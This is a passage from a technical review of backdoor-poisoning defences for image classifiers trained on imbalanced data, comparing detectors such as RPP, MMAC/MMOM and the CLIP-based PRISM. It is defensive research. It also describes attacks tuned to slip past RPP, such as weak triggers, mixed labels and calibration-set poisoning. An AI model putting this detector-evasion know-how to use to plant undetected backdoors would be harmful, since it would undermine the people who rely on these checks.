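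The table shows averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, calculated for this report from the results of Lin and colleagues. TED tracks how an image's representation changes from layer to layer, IBD-PSC checks whether a prediction stays the same when the network's parameters are changed, and BBCaL perturbs the input at random. Each cell again gives the percentage of poisoned samples detected and the percentage of clean samples wrongly flagged.

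| Detector | IR 1 | IR 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 65.6 / 11.3 | 0.1 / 1.8 |
| ASSET | 81.5 / 14.4 | 4.9 / 2.0 |
| BBCaL | 89.0 / 12.4 | 34.5 / 30.4 |
| TED | 90.9 / 9.9 | 36.9 / 20.5 |
| IBD-PSC | 91.3 / 9.9 | 43.2 / 24.2 |
| RPP | 94.9 / 9.1 | 59.2 / 13.0 |

RPP did best at an IR of 200 but still missed about four in ten poisoned samples. Testing samples one at a time isn't enough by itself, since BBCaL also does this and, at the same IR, flagged poisoned samples only slightly more often than clean ones. Lin and colleagues blame BBCaL's fixed thresholds.

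The researchers compared their own method, RPP, with detectors that kept their recommended settings and received no extra tuning for imbalance. RPP set a new threshold for each dataset from 100 clean images, so part of its advantage may come from this recalibration. Setting every detector's threshold on the same 100 images would show how much of the advantage remains.

The same detector, RPP, did well when the poison was labelled as a small class. For BadNets at an IR of 200, it found 90.0% of the poison and flagged 6.0% of clean samples when the target was a minority class, compared with 83.3% and 14.3% when the target was the majority class. Very stable predictions are more suspicious for a rare class than for one the model already favours. The difference is modest, though, and RPP found only 79.6% of the poison when the target was a medium-sized class.

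On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally long-tailed collection of wildlife photographs, RPP found 75% to 87% of the poison, depending on the attack, and flagged 11% to 24% of clean images. This result is useful because the other experiments created imbalance by deleting images.

### What RPP's guarantees cover

One of RPP's two theoretical claims is an upper bound on false positives. With 100 calibration samples and the usual settings, RPP should flag at most about 6% of clean samples on average, but in the main tests with BadNets the rate reached 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet.

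An unlucky choice of calibration samples can't account for rates that high. If the bound's assumptions hold, the rate for a particular set of 100 calibration samples should rarely exceed about 11% (own arithmetic). The bound assumes that the calibration samples behave like the clean training samples, but the preliminary model has trained on the clean training samples and not on the calibration samples. Networks are usually more certain about pictures they have trained on, which would push more clean training pictures below the cutoff.

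The class mix of the calibration samples may also affect the false-positive rate. When Lin and colleagues drew these samples with the same imbalance as the training set, the highest rate across five datasets was 13.7%. But the rate also fell for ImageNet-10, which is balanced, so something other than class mix must have differed between the tests.

When poison is rare, false positives can far outnumber the poisoned images. The CIFAR-10 set with an IR of 100 has 5,450 clean images, and a poisoning rate of 0.3% means about 16 poisoned ones. RPP found all the BadNets images but wrongly flagged 9.2% of the clean ones, or about 500. A developer who deleted everything flagged would lose roughly 30 clean images for each poisoned one removed. That could be serious for a class with only 50 images if many of the false positives were in that class, and Lin and colleagues warn that underrepresented groups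 may have uneven false-positive rates.

The second claim is that RPP will certainly detect a poisoned sample if the trigger's length is at least

σ × (Φ⁻¹(a − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(b)).

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and a is the probability the model gives the target class when the trigger is present. ζ is the detection threshold, and b is an upper limit on how often noise alone makes the model choose the target. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 1, a = 0.99, ζ = 0.09 and b = 0.1, the required length is about 2.6 (own arithmetic).

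The published proof doesn't establish this guarantee. It assumes that the triggered sample's score is below ζ, which already means that RPP detects it, and derives the minimum length from there. This shows that detection requires a minimum trigger length, not that every trigger of that length will be detected. A defender also can't apply the formula to an unknown attack, because the length and the value of a both depend on the trigger.

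The measured detection rates don't depend on the proof, but they fall when the attacker plans for RPP. In one test, Lin and colleagues kept the BadNets trigger shorter than 0.8 and raised the poisoning rate to 10% to keep ASR above 90%. In another, the attacker relabeled 80% of the poisoned samples as usual and kept the original labels on the other 20%, adding noise along with the trigger.

| IR | Weak trigger: poison found / clean flagged | Mixed labels: poison found / clean flagged |
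|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% / 15.9% | 90.0% / 6.8% |
| 2 | 92.0% / 12.4% | 81.5% / 13.1% |
| 100 | 71.0% / 22.8% | 61.8% / 16.9% |
| 200 | 46.5% / 23.0% | 59.7% / 26.4% |

The weak-trigger attack is stealthy but needs a much higher poisoning rate, which other checks might detect. But even on balanced data, RPP detected only 90% of the samples in the mixed-label attack. Neither test included poisoning of the calibration set, which would directly undermine the threshold.

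Balancing and detection can also interfere with each other. With logit adjustment at an IR of 100, RPP found 97.8% of the BadNets poison but wrongly flagged 26.1% of clean samples. In the main comparison, without logit adjustment, it found all the poison and wrongly flagged 9.2% of clean samples.

### Large margins with two possible causes

A defender who has only a finished model can't count its training samples, but can examine how strongly it favours each class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, compute the maximum margin of each class c,

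M_c = max over all inputs x of [f_c(x) − highest score of any other class],

where f_c(x) is the model's score for class c. They start from several random inputs, adjust each one to increase the margin, and keep the largest result. If one class has a much larger maximum margin than the rest, the detector reports a backdoor with that class as its target. The method needs no clean samples and doesn't assume a particular kind of trigger.

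Suppose a model scores the true class of every clean picture at least τ points above any other class, and does the same for the target class of every triggered picture. Adding the trigger to a clean picture from another class must then raise the target class's score relative to the true class's by at least 2τ. If the same trigger appears on a picture that already belongs to the target class, and the effects add up, the margin could reach 3τ. Scores in a deep network don't add up so neatly, but this simplified case shows why a backdoor can inflate one class's margin.

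Severe imbalance may have a similar effect. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) treats backdoors and majority bias as two forms of overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training data too closely. A 2025 follow-up by the same researchers, which Lin and colleagues cite, reports that imbalance distorts margins.

A large clean class could therefore look like the target of a backdoor. The detector could also miss a small poisoned class, because a large class with an inflated margin could make the small class's margin seem less unusual. Wang, Miller and Kesidis don't measure how often either error occurs. A reasonable check for false alarms would be to run the detector on clean models trained at several imbalance ratios and count how often it flags the largest class.

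They mainly aim to repair the model after training. They cap each neuron's activity, which restricts how far any input can push a class score, and choose the caps using 50 clean images per class on CIFAR-10. For backdoors, they use their method MMAC to find caps that reduce the maximum margins while keeping the scores of clean images close to their original values.

On balanced CIFAR-10, MMAC cut ASR from at least 94% to below 5% for five of six attacks. It was unreliable against the sixth, a faint chessboard pattern, with an average ASR of 26%. An extended version, MMDF, treats large differences between the original and repaired models as signs of a trigger. It kept average ASR below 4% for all six attacks. Clean accuracy on models without a backdoor fell from 91.4% to 89.0% with MMDF and 87.5% with MMAC.

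Preserving the scores of clean images makes sense for a backdoored model that classifies them correctly, but not for an imbalanced model that often gets rare classes wrong. Another version, MMOM, therefore chooses the limits by how well the model predicts the correct labels. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an IR of 100, MMOM raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.0%, while MMAC lowered it slightly to 72.6%. Without its penalty on large margins, MMOM did better on the most common class and worse on the rarest, which supports the link between margins and majority bias.

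MMOM can't restore features that a network never learned. On CIFAR-100 with 50 rare classes of five images each, most of the rare classes had zero accuracy, and MMOM reduced overall accuracy from 39.2% to 37.1%. A training-time correction that adjusts scores by class size reached 46.5%.

Someone who downloads a model may not know whether a large margin comes from a backdoor, imbalance or both. The repair for a backdoor doesn't fix imbalance, and Wang, Miller and Kesidis don't test whether the repair for imbalance also removes a backdoor. They suggest running MMDF and MMOM together as future work. Testing the combination on models with both problems would be particularly useful, with a large class as the backdoor's target in some models and a small class in others.

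### Checking predictions with another model

A defence can also avoid the victim model's class bias by using a model trained on different data. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRISM, which checks each prediction with a vision-language model such as CLIP. If CLIP rates the victim model's answer as much less plausible than another class, PRISM uses CLIP's answer instead.

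PRISM still depends on class statistics, but it gathers them from the images the model receives after deployment. For each predicted class, it tracks how strongly CLIP supports the victim model's prediction and sets a threshold from the mean, spread and skewness of those values. It uses a simpler threshold until it has processed about 100 samples. PRISM could therefore have trouble with a class that rarely appears after deployment, even if the training set contained many examples of it.

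Xu and colleagues tested PRISM with three attacks on 17 datasets, ten of them balanced and the others with IRs of up to 86.5. After the defence, ASR was at most 6.7% in every test. The four most uneven datasets gave these results:

| Dataset | IR | CLIP's accuracy alone | Victim model's accuracy | ASR after defence, three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 12.5 | 25.1% | 97.8% | 2.5% / 0.0% / 6.7% |
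| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 16.0 | 41.4% | 63.0% | 0.0% / 4.8% / 4.8% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 37.7 | 62.2% | 66.1% | 2.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 86.5 | 81.6% | 68.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |

Imbalance evidently didn't stop PRISM from working, but these numbers don't show how imbalance affected the attacks. They give ASR only after the defence, so an attack that succeeded 99% of the time beforehand could look the same as one that succeeded 50%. Every attack also targeted class 0, and the datasets differ in content as well as imbalance.

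The zero success rate on Caltech101, the most uneven dataset, may be largely due to CLIP, which on its own was 13 points more accurate than the victim model. GTSRB is a harder test because CLIP recognised only a quarter of the signs. PRISM still kept ASR below 7% there, although it lowered clean accuracy by about 5 or 6 points in two of the three tests. To learn whether small or large target classes are harder to defend, an experimenter would need to vary the target class within one dataset and report ASR both before and after the defence.
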